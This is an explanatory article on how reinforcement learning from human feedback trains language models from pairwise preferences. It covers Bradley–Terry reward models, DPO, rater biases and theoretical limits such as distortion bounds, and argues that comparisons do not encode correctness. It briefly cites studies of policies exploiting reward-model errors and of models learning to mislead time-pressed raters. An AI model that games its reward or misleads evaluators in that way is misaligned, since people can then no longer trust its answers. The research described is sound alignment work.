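# Preference and correctness: why training on human comparisons does not teach a language model to reason correctly

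## How preference training works, and what a reward for correctness would be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Before further training, it just continues whatever text it receives, in the style of the web pages it learned from. RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant that answers questions. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the system with RLHF.

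A rater who prefers one answer is judging it better than the other, not necessarily correct. This hardly matters for a poem, which isn't expected to be correct, but it matters a good deal for a sum, a proof or a computer program, where the better of two answers can still be wrong.

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the training that follows the initial pass over web text. Developers also train the model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it on tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert credits RLHF mostly with improving style and capturing preferences that are hard to put into numbers, and with a smaller gain in ability. What RLHF teaches about correctness therefore helps determine which tasks developers can safely leave to human comparisons.

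### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions, though imperfectly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI reused the methods from their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for ChatGPT.

The developers then give this model a prompt and sample two answers from it. The answers usually differ, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and each sample is drawn separately. In this role the model is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is an answer.

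A rater reads both answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up one item of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having raters rank four to nine answers at once, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

Asking a person about every answer the policy produces during training would cost far too much, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the rater. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that a rater prefers A:

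P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the approach into modern machine learning, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and −1 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 99.

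Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices that raters in fact made. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes hard to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's.

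In the last step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The policy does not get the raw score, however. Its objective has a penalty in it:

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Outside that range the scores are unreliable, and a policy can raise them by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The penalty depends only on how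 far the policy has moved, so it is the same whether the movement leads towards right answers or away from them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. Under the objective above, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

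### A comparison and a check

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24. Answer A is "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398." Answer B is "311." The product is 408, so both are wrong. A sensible rater will still prefer A, which shows its working, uses a sound method and comes closer.

The data records only "A over B". The reward model learns to score A above B, and the policy learns to write more answers like A. The entry would be the same if A had got 17 × 4 right and arrived at 408. If both answers had been right, the rater would still have picked one, perhaps for its layout. Some interfaces let the rater declare a tie, but the entry doesn't show whether both answers were right or both were wrong.

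Ground truth is whether an answer is correct, regardless of what any rater thinks. A check tries to compare each answer with ground truth separately. If the correct answer is 408, it gives both 398 and 311 a score of zero. The program that runs the check, called the checker, can also make mistakes. For example, it may look for digits and fail an answer that ends in "four hundred and eight". Judging a right answer wrong is called a false rejection, and judging a wrong answer right is called a false acceptance.

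Preferring A is still reasonable. A model that splits a product into parts and slips once is nearer to multiplying correctly than a model that guesses, and a correctness reward that gives both answers zero doesn't capture that difference. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is often only the better of those shown, and that sometimes all of them are wrong, but that a model can still learn from the comparison if the rater has judged it well.

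Developers can also use pairwise comparisons to train for correctness if they already know which answers are right, by building pairs in which the right answer always wins. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert points out that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such pairs is still a preference model, with correctness as the preference. He contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which is trained on single answers labelled right or wrong and outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Both methods require someone to check the answers beforehand, which is not done for ordinary preference data.

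### Why developers chose comparisons

Comparisons came into use for tasks that nobody knew how to score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer can write a formula that roughly captures the task, but a system trained on the formula will often maximise it without doing what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't work either if the robot's body is very different from a human's. People can still recognise a good performance, so Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give one a numerical score, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

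Summaries raise the same difficulty in text. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote, and its scores correlate poorly with human opinion. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human comparisons instead. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references. The method succeeded on a task where a careful reader's opinion is about as good a measure of quality as anyone can get. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish, and that a mathematics problem or a test that code must pass is a different case. The prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' data were mostly ones with no right answer, and open-ended writing and brainstorming made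 up about 57% of them.

Another argument for comparisons is that picking the better of two answers takes less skill than writing a good one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their whole approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They note that this assumption can fail when there are few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no question, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

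Arithmetic is close to that exception. A rater who sees only the answer "311" has to do the multiplication to judge it, but one who sees the working can check each line and could catch an error such as 17 × 4 = 58. The argument from effort depends on whether raters with limited time and patience do catch such errors, which is an empirical question.

### Where correctness can get lost

Correctness can be lost at three points in this process, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

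Preference data records which of two answers a rater ranked higher, but not whether that answer is correct, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Lambert describes interfaces on which raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Even if developers kept the ratings, a strong preference would not show that the answer is correct.

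The data depend on what raters notice and value. Raters overlook errors and like features unrelated to truth. Lambert lists length, formatting, a good opening and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. The data also depend on the raters' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project, raters thought the model's summaries were good while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Training the raters more closely largely fixed this, and in the new project raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. But this fix requires researchers who can tell good output from bad. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming that a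 rater answers at random 10% of the time. More data will average out random errors like these, but it will reinforce an error that most raters share.

The reward model imitates the rater imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters it had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed among themselves at about the same rate, 72.6%, so the imitation was perhaps as good as the data allowed. But these figures measure agreement with people, and a reward model that matched its raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a good policy.

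Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment with raters who checked answers and code against the clock, provide a vocabulary for most of this. They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developers want: the answer is right, or the program works. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training on a large scale.
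- Human approval is what developers can collect, typically from individual raters in a hurry. It carries the raters' weaknesses with it.
- The trained proxy is an automatic stand-in for approval, usually a reward model. It takes on the weaknesses of human approval, and it is the only one of the three that the policy meets in training.

Human approval differs from true correctness in what it rewards, and the proxy differs from approval because it imitates approval imperfectly. This scheme does not separately account for the form of the judgment, meaning whether people judge answers singly or compare them. Wen and colleagues measure approval by having people judge one answer at a time, and only one of the three proxies they trained against came from pairwise choices. Showing what is lost by ranking answers therefore requires a different kind of evidence.

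Two proposals would change the source of the reward. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checker, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for any other. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the comparison and the reward model but replaces some or all of the human raters with a language model that critiques and compares answers using a written list of principles.

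## Theory: what a set of comparisons can reveal about an answer

Under the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two scores affects a rater's choice, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. This leaves a freedom in the scores that no amount of data removes. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. It could be 5 for a question about arithmetic and −40 for one about French history. Adding it to every score gives a new scoring rule, r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + c(x), and the gaps stay as they were:

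r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Both rules therefore predict the same choices and have the same loss on any set of preference data. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this still holds when raters rank several answers at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt. A high score does not mean that an answer is right, or even good.

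### Why training survives an arbitrary zero

This sounds fatal, but for ordinary RLHF it isn't. Take the RLHF objective, with its KL penalty weighted by β, for a single prompt. Write π(A) for the probability the policy gives to answer A and π₀(A) for the probability under the starting model. At the maximum, a small change in any π(A) brings no gain, which gives the condition

r(x, A) − β × (log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + 1) + λ = 0

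where λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Solving for π(A) gives the best policy:

π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(r(x, A)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(B) × exp(r(x, B)/β) over all possible answers B. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the top of the fraction and every term of Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

In the multiplication example, suppose that the starting model answers 398 with probability 0.2 and 311 with probability 0.8, and that β is 1. If 398 scores two points higher than 311, its odds are multiplied by exp(2), about 7.4, and its probability rises to 65%. The result is the same whether the scores are 3 and 1 or −7 and −9. The policy must give some answer, so its probabilities have to add up to one, and the gap between the scores is enough to determine them.

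*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the general result that unlimited comparisons determine the best policy, though not the reward itself, if raters see everything that affects the score and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Where the zero and the unit matter

Other uses of a reward model do need an absolute scale, such as setting a pass mark below which the system withholds its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry score is not a probability of being correct, so a developer who wants to block unsafe answers or send hard questions elsewhere has to add a step that converts scores into probabilities.

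Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, show what happens without a pass mark in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If all N are bad, it returns the least bad. In their experiments the number of unacceptable answers returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let raters reject every answer on offer, and to fix the score of rejection at zero. The chance of choosing answer A from a set is then

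P(A chosen) = exp(R(A)) / (1 + sum of exp(R) over all answers in the set)

and a positive R(A) means that raters would sooner accept A than reject everything. With this threshold the system returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for cases where neither answer was valid, but its makers threw those cases out before training. The threshold is still the rater's own, however. A rater who overlooks the slip in "17 × 4 = 58" will accept 398.

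Raters can compare "I don't know" with other answers, so the missing zero does no harm when a model abstains. But the comparisons may not show how much better one answer is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to earn a prize or −10. The safe action is like abstaining, and the risky one is like guessing. Raters who never make a mistake will prefer a right guess to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong guess, whether the prize is 1 or 100. Guessing is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10, so these preferences don't show whether the model should guess.

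Scores from different prompts cannot be meaningfully compared, for example to find the worst answers a system gave last week, when each prompt has its own zero. Trade-offs between prompts also need a common unit. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began. They also prove that no algorithm using only choices between answers can always pick the most preferred model available to it. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, and another improves spelling and style on two. The second model wins on two prompts out of three,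 though the medical correction is worth 100 units and the other improvements 0.2 each.

Mixing preference scores with a check is risky for the same reasons. Suppose a developer multiplies the score by 1 if the answer passes the check and by 0 if it fails. If the arbitrary constant makes every score for that prompt negative, right answers get a lower reward than wrong ones, which get 0. Adding the two rewards avoids this, since the constant cancels again, but the developer must still decide how many points of preference a correct answer is worth. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains agents for software work, never compares a working program with a broken one, because it fits Bradley–Terry scores only among attempts with the same verified outcome and then recentres them.

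### What the ranking encodes

Raters may also rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a rater gives an answer 1.0 point for being correct and 1.5 points for being polished. A polished wrong answer then scores 1.5 and a plain correct one 1.0, so the rater prefers the wrong answer with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%.

Nothing has gone wrong statistically. The rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and takes correctness into account, and with enough data the reward model will learn these scores to any precision, up to the harmless constant. The trouble comes from what the scores add together. How much damage it does depends on which answers the policy can already write. Take a hard question that the starting model gets right 40% of the time, but only ever in plain form, and let β be 0.5:

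| Answer | Rater's score | Share before training | Share under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1.0 | 40% | 32% |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| Wrong, polished | 1.5 | 30% | 65% |

Training has lowered accuracy from 40% to 32%, even though the reward model is perfect by its own standard. The same rater can also raise accuracy. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be polished before training, the bonus for polish would favour neither. The bonus for correctness would then multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(2), raising accuracy from 40% to 83%. A preference for polish is dangerous when polish is easier to produce than a right answer, which may well be the case on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

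The two weights are also hard to tell apart in practice. If every correct answer in the data is polished and every wrong one is plain, the comparisons reveal only the weights' total, 2.5, and a reward model that scores only polish fits the data as well as the true one. Zhao gives a medical example in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater values either caution or brevity, so we can't tell from it how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

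### Comparisons that do carry correctness

The format of the data is not to blame for this, because pairs built so that the right answer wins do carry correctness. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a formula that shows why. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning answers come from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answers come independently from another, p₋. Bradley–Terry then fits exactly, and the score is

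r(x, A) = log(p₊(A) / p₋(A))

plus the usual constant. Now let someone with an answer key build the pairs, a little carelessly, so that the winner is correct 90% of the time and the loser 10% of the time. Assume that these slips have nothing to do with style. Any correct answer is then nine times as likely to turn up as a winner as it would be as a loser, relative to its share of the correct answers, and its score is log 9, about 2.2. Any wrong answer scores −2.2. A polished wrong answer gets the same score as a plain one, because polish no longer affects who wins.

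Developers can write down a rule for deciding which of two answers is better. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions first on whether they attempt an answer when the supplied documents contain one, then on faithfulness to those documents, then on correctness, then on completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides the pair. If the documents do not contain the answer, abstaining wins. The rule produced 1,220 usable pairs from 3,600 comparisons, and the rest were ties. Because correctness comes third, the reward model is trained to prefer a wrong answer that the documents support over a right one that they don't.

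What comparisons reveal also depends on how a developer selects the pairs. Developers often draw N answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) works out which reward Bradley–Terry training learns from such data and how that reward changes with N. A larger N makes the winner better by the judge's standard, but if all N answers are wrong, the winner is wrong too.

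### What disagreement among raters reveals

If 62 raters out of 100 prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry model puts the reward gap between the two answers at log(62/38), about 0.5. If 95 prefer it, the gap is about 2.9. The more evenly the raters split, the smaller the estimated gap. If all 100 agree, the data give the order but no finite size for the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy raters can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Perfect raters reveal only the order, which is why their choices could not show the size of the prize in the guessing example. If raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows, at exactly the rate the model assumes, their choices also reveal its size.

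The result depends on that exact rate, and on seeing each pair many times, as Skalse and colleagues stress. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify that rate. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to that value and picks the answer with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic curve. If it followed a bell curve instead, the same percentages would imply different gaps in value. In reward modelling, each answer also typically appears in only one comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. The reward model therefore has to infer the percentage from choices about similar answers.

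Whitfill and Slocum object that agreement among raters does not measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to advice they can see is dangerous, so Bradley–Terry gives the two improvements equal weight. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to swap one answer for the other, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve allows. A model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, though this test favours the model that had seen payments. Asking for amounts took only 6–10% longer than asking for choices alone. Payments can measure how much an error matters to a rater only if the rater has noticed it.

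### Raters who attend unevenly

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail to fit the raters' preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds scores whose predicted probabilities are as close as possible to those preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which answers the developers chose to compare, as well as on what the raters thought of them.

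Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies one likely cause. Raters may split evenly over two answers because the answers are about equally good. They may also split evenly because one is much better for a reason that few of them notice. Bradley–Terry reads both cases as a small gap. Xing separates them by writing the log odds that a rater prefers A to B as

log odds = d + a × (R(A) − R(B))

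R is the score the rater would give after considering everything relevant. The multiplier a measures how much attention the rater gives the pair, and d is a default bias, for instance towards the answer shown first. Both a and d can vary from pair to pair.

If a rater pays equal attention to every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model still fits perfectly, and the level of attention only stretches or shrinks the scores. The model also fits perfectly when the default pull comes from a fixed bonus for each answer, such as a liking for a familiar format, because the bonus becomes part of the score. The rater who adds 1.5 for polish is an example. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a reward model tracks correctness.

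Uneven attention breaks the fit and can reverse the ranking. Suppose that proof A is correct but terse, B has a subtle gap, and C is plainly wrong, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters find A hard to follow, so only 52.5% prefer it to B and the same share prefer it to C, while 62% prefer B to C. These figures correspond to log odds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. No three scores can match them, because the gap from A to C would have to equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, which is 0.6 rather than 0.1. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C. The flawed proof B ranks above the correct one even though the majority was right about every pair, and unlimited data would not change that order. This happens because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A in the fit.

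Counting majorities would have put A first here, but changing the method does not solve the problem in general. Xing proves that if the default pull can differ from pair to pair, any true scores are compatible with any observed percentages, so no method can recover the scores from choices alone. Even when there is no pull and the attention is known, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention means about a hundred times as many comparisons.

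Some evidence suggests that real votes behave this way. Xing analyzed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 language models and measured how much of the voting pattern no set of scores could reproduce. The share was 4.2%, against 2.5% expected from chance, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win. Pooling votes from many people on many prompts can also produce the same inconsistency without any lapse of attention.

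Xing also looked for a measurement that could distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference. In an existing dataset, 25 people had judged which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. Their choices were almost useless for estimating its size, but their response times were more informative, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. Judging bars is very different from judging proofs, but annotation platforms could easily record response times too.

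### Replacing Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model used only to pick the best of several answers needs only to rank them correctly, so any increasing function of the true score will do. Their alternative ignores which answers were paired. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones and uses the classifier's log odds as the score. In more than 12,000 runs, with existing reward models in place of human raters, the classifiers were generally better at picking from 500 samples, and their performance fell less as the labels became less accurate. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

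However, the class labels record whether an answer won its comparison, not whether it is right, so in the multiplication example the wrong answer 398 goes into the winning class. Each prompt supplies one winner and one loser however badly the model did on it, so the classifier, like Bradley–Terry, cannot determine what score separates right answers from wrong ones. The argument from order is also not sufficient for RLHF. Stretching the scores doesn't change which of 500 answers comes first, but it does change exp(r/β), and therefore the policy.

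Another proposal in the same paper does bear on the missing zero. Sun and colleagues had their simulated raters compare answers to different prompts, and the resulting reward models improved, most of all when the answers to each prompt were similar. In principle, such comparisons give all the prompts a common zero, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt. It is less clear that people could make these comparisons reliably. And if the reward models used as simulated raters were trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt, their comparisons across prompts would depend on the constants that such pairs leave undetermined.

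*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still trains on pairs but replaces the single score with a probability for each grade on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. A wide spread of grades can represent uncertainty or disagreement among raters. To anchor the scale, the method also uses labels that mark individual answers as good, normal or bad, and training pushes the grades into the matching part of the scale. Adding these labels changed the average score on four reward-model benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. This is not very surprising, because such benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks answers correctly, and an anchor can move every answer up or down the scale without changing their order.

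## Theory: why perfect comparisons can still select the wrong strategy

A model cannot learn a separate way of answering every possible question, so it learns habits, such as going back over its work, and applies each of them to many questions. A habit is worth having if its gains on some questions outweigh its losses on others, but comparisons show only which answer is better, not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training can therefore go badly wrong even when the comparisons are unlimited and free of mistakes. They think this partly explains why RLHF has done so little for reasoning.

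### Queries as voters

Zhao and colleagues use a simplified picture of training in which a model has already learned a fixed set of strategies from web text, and later training changes only which strategy it uses for which query. The model sorts each query into one of a limited number of internal categories, and each category has a strategy attached, or a probability for each strategy. They cite evidence for this picture, such as the fact that models show reasoning behaviours before anyone trains them to reason, but acknowledge that it is debated. Their argument doesn't depend heavily on it, since a model that acquired new strategies during training would still have to choose among them.

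Choosing one strategy for a whole category of queries is like holding an election in which the strategies are the candidates and the queries are the voters. Each query's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer it. Earlier work on voting and RLHF treated the raters as the voters, so the problems it described came from disagreement among raters. Here, the wrong strategy can win even if one perfectly consistent person judges every answer.

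RLHF follows a voting rule known as the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, so a candidate's points are the number of times voters rank it above another candidate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates in the same order as their Borda points if data are unlimited and each candidate can take any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each candidate, averaged over its opponents, must equal the actual one, because otherwise changing that candidate's score would lower the loss. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so candidates with more wins get higher scores.

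Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this picks the wrong strategy. The model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. These values fit their example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, but A wins the most comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores A at about 0.47, C at 0 and B at −0.47, so training moves the policy towards A.

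A better voting rule would not fix this. If C were worth 0.1 on the third query instead of 0.5, its total would drop to 1.9 and A would be the right choice. The rankings would be the same in both cases, so any method that uses only rankings must choose the wrong strategy in one of them.

Zhao and colleagues call C a compromise candidate and describe such candidates as the main weakness of the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring compromises. Both descriptions can be true. C comes within a point of winning without a single first place, which is better than it would do in most elections, but the rule still does not account for C's losses being small and its gain being large.

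The result also depends on which other answers are candidates. If we add two slightly worse copies of C, each ranked just below it on every query, there are five candidates and a first place is worth four points. A then gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and C gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so C now wins, though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that Bradley–Terry reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in general. Near-copies are common when a language model writes the candidates, because it tends to produce the same answer in many wordings.

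The match with Borda may not hold when a single rater labels each pair. In that case, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects head-to-head majorities. A would also win by head-to-head majority, with or without the copies, because it beats every rival on two queries out of three.

### A rater who puts correctness first

The argument holds even if the rater never trades correctness for something else. Suppose a model has a direct strategy and a cautious one that rechecks its steps. Out of ten problems, the direct strategy solves six. The cautious one solves the same six and three more, and both fail on the last. The rater always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and picks the shorter answer if both are right or both are wrong.

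The direct strategy wins seven comparisons out of ten. A model that can't tell beforehand which problems need care will learn to answer directly, and it will get 60% of all problems right instead of 90%.

A reward model that recognises every correct answer could still select the wrong strategy. Let c be the value of being correct and d the value of being direct. We can infer only that c is greater than d and that d is greater than zero from the rater's choices. The direct strategy is worth 0.6c + d on average and the cautious one 0.9c. The direct strategy is therefore worth more if correctness is worth twice as much as directness, but the cautious one is worth more if correctness is worth five times as much, and both ratios are consistent with every choice the rater made.

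### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion:

distortion = (average value of the best model available) / (average value of the model chosen)

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Choosing A in the three-query example gives 2.3 / 2 = 1.15, which is mild. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much worse. For any pretrained model with m strategies, and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is some objective for which

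distortion ≥ Ω(√m)

where Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". This holds even if every comparison is accurate, the method can request as many as it likes during training, and the values of the m strategies on each query lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It does require far more possible queries than strategies or internal categories. In full, the bound is Ω of the smaller of √m and

|Q| / (√(|Q| × (log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|)

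where |Q| is the number of queries, |Z| the number of categories and |Φ| the number of ways of sorting queries that the model could learn.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose there are 100 strategies, and divide the queries at random into ten groups. With enough queries, some division gives every category a nearly even mix of the ten groups, however the model learns to sort queries into categories. Suppose strategy 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for those in group 2, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order.

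The training method produces a model from these rankings. In each category, that model must give at least one of the first ten strategies a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that in one category this is strategy 7. Suppose also that for queries from group 7 in this category, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing, while for the other queries every strategy is worth about 0.01. These values agree with the rankings, so the method would still have produced the same model. The model's average value in this category is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used strategy 7 would average 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With m strategies and √m groups, the ratio grows in proportion to √m.

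This is a worst case, constructed after the fact to defeat the method. The theorem doesn't show that correctness in mathematics is one of the bad objectives, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has. The condition on categories is also awkward to take literally, because a real network's internal state differs for almost every prompt, and a model that could treat every query separately would need only the rankings. So |Z| has to mean something like the number of kinds of query the model can usefully treat differently. That number may well be small for hard problems, because a model often can't tell in advance where it will make a mistake.

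Worst cases can also be less severe when the values have structure. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that each candidate's value is a weighted sum of known features, and obtains bounds that depend on the number of features rather than the number of candidates. But it studies an ordinary election, without the step of sorting queries into categories.

The error rate of noisy raters can reveal how large the gap between two answers is, but Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on how the noise relates to the answers' values. Suppose a rater prefers A to B with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is the value of an answer. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of u as the score, but the choices now reveal ratios between values, not differences. A query on which two strategies are worth 1 and 0.1 produces the same percentages as one on which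 they are worth 0.01 and 0.001, so the method can't learn which query matters more. The arbitrary constant added to each query's scores becomes an unknown multiplier on the query's importance. In this case the bound rises to Ω(m), up to logarithmic factors, partly because the values no longer have to add up to 1 on each query.

### Disagreement and limited reward models

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion to the more familiar case in which the voters are raters with different tastes. They assume Bradley–Terry noise with sharpness η, which is high when raters nearly always pick the answer they value more. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF's worst-case distortion without a KL penalty is at least about η and at most of order η², and no method can guarantee distortion below about η/2 if each rater supplies one comparison.

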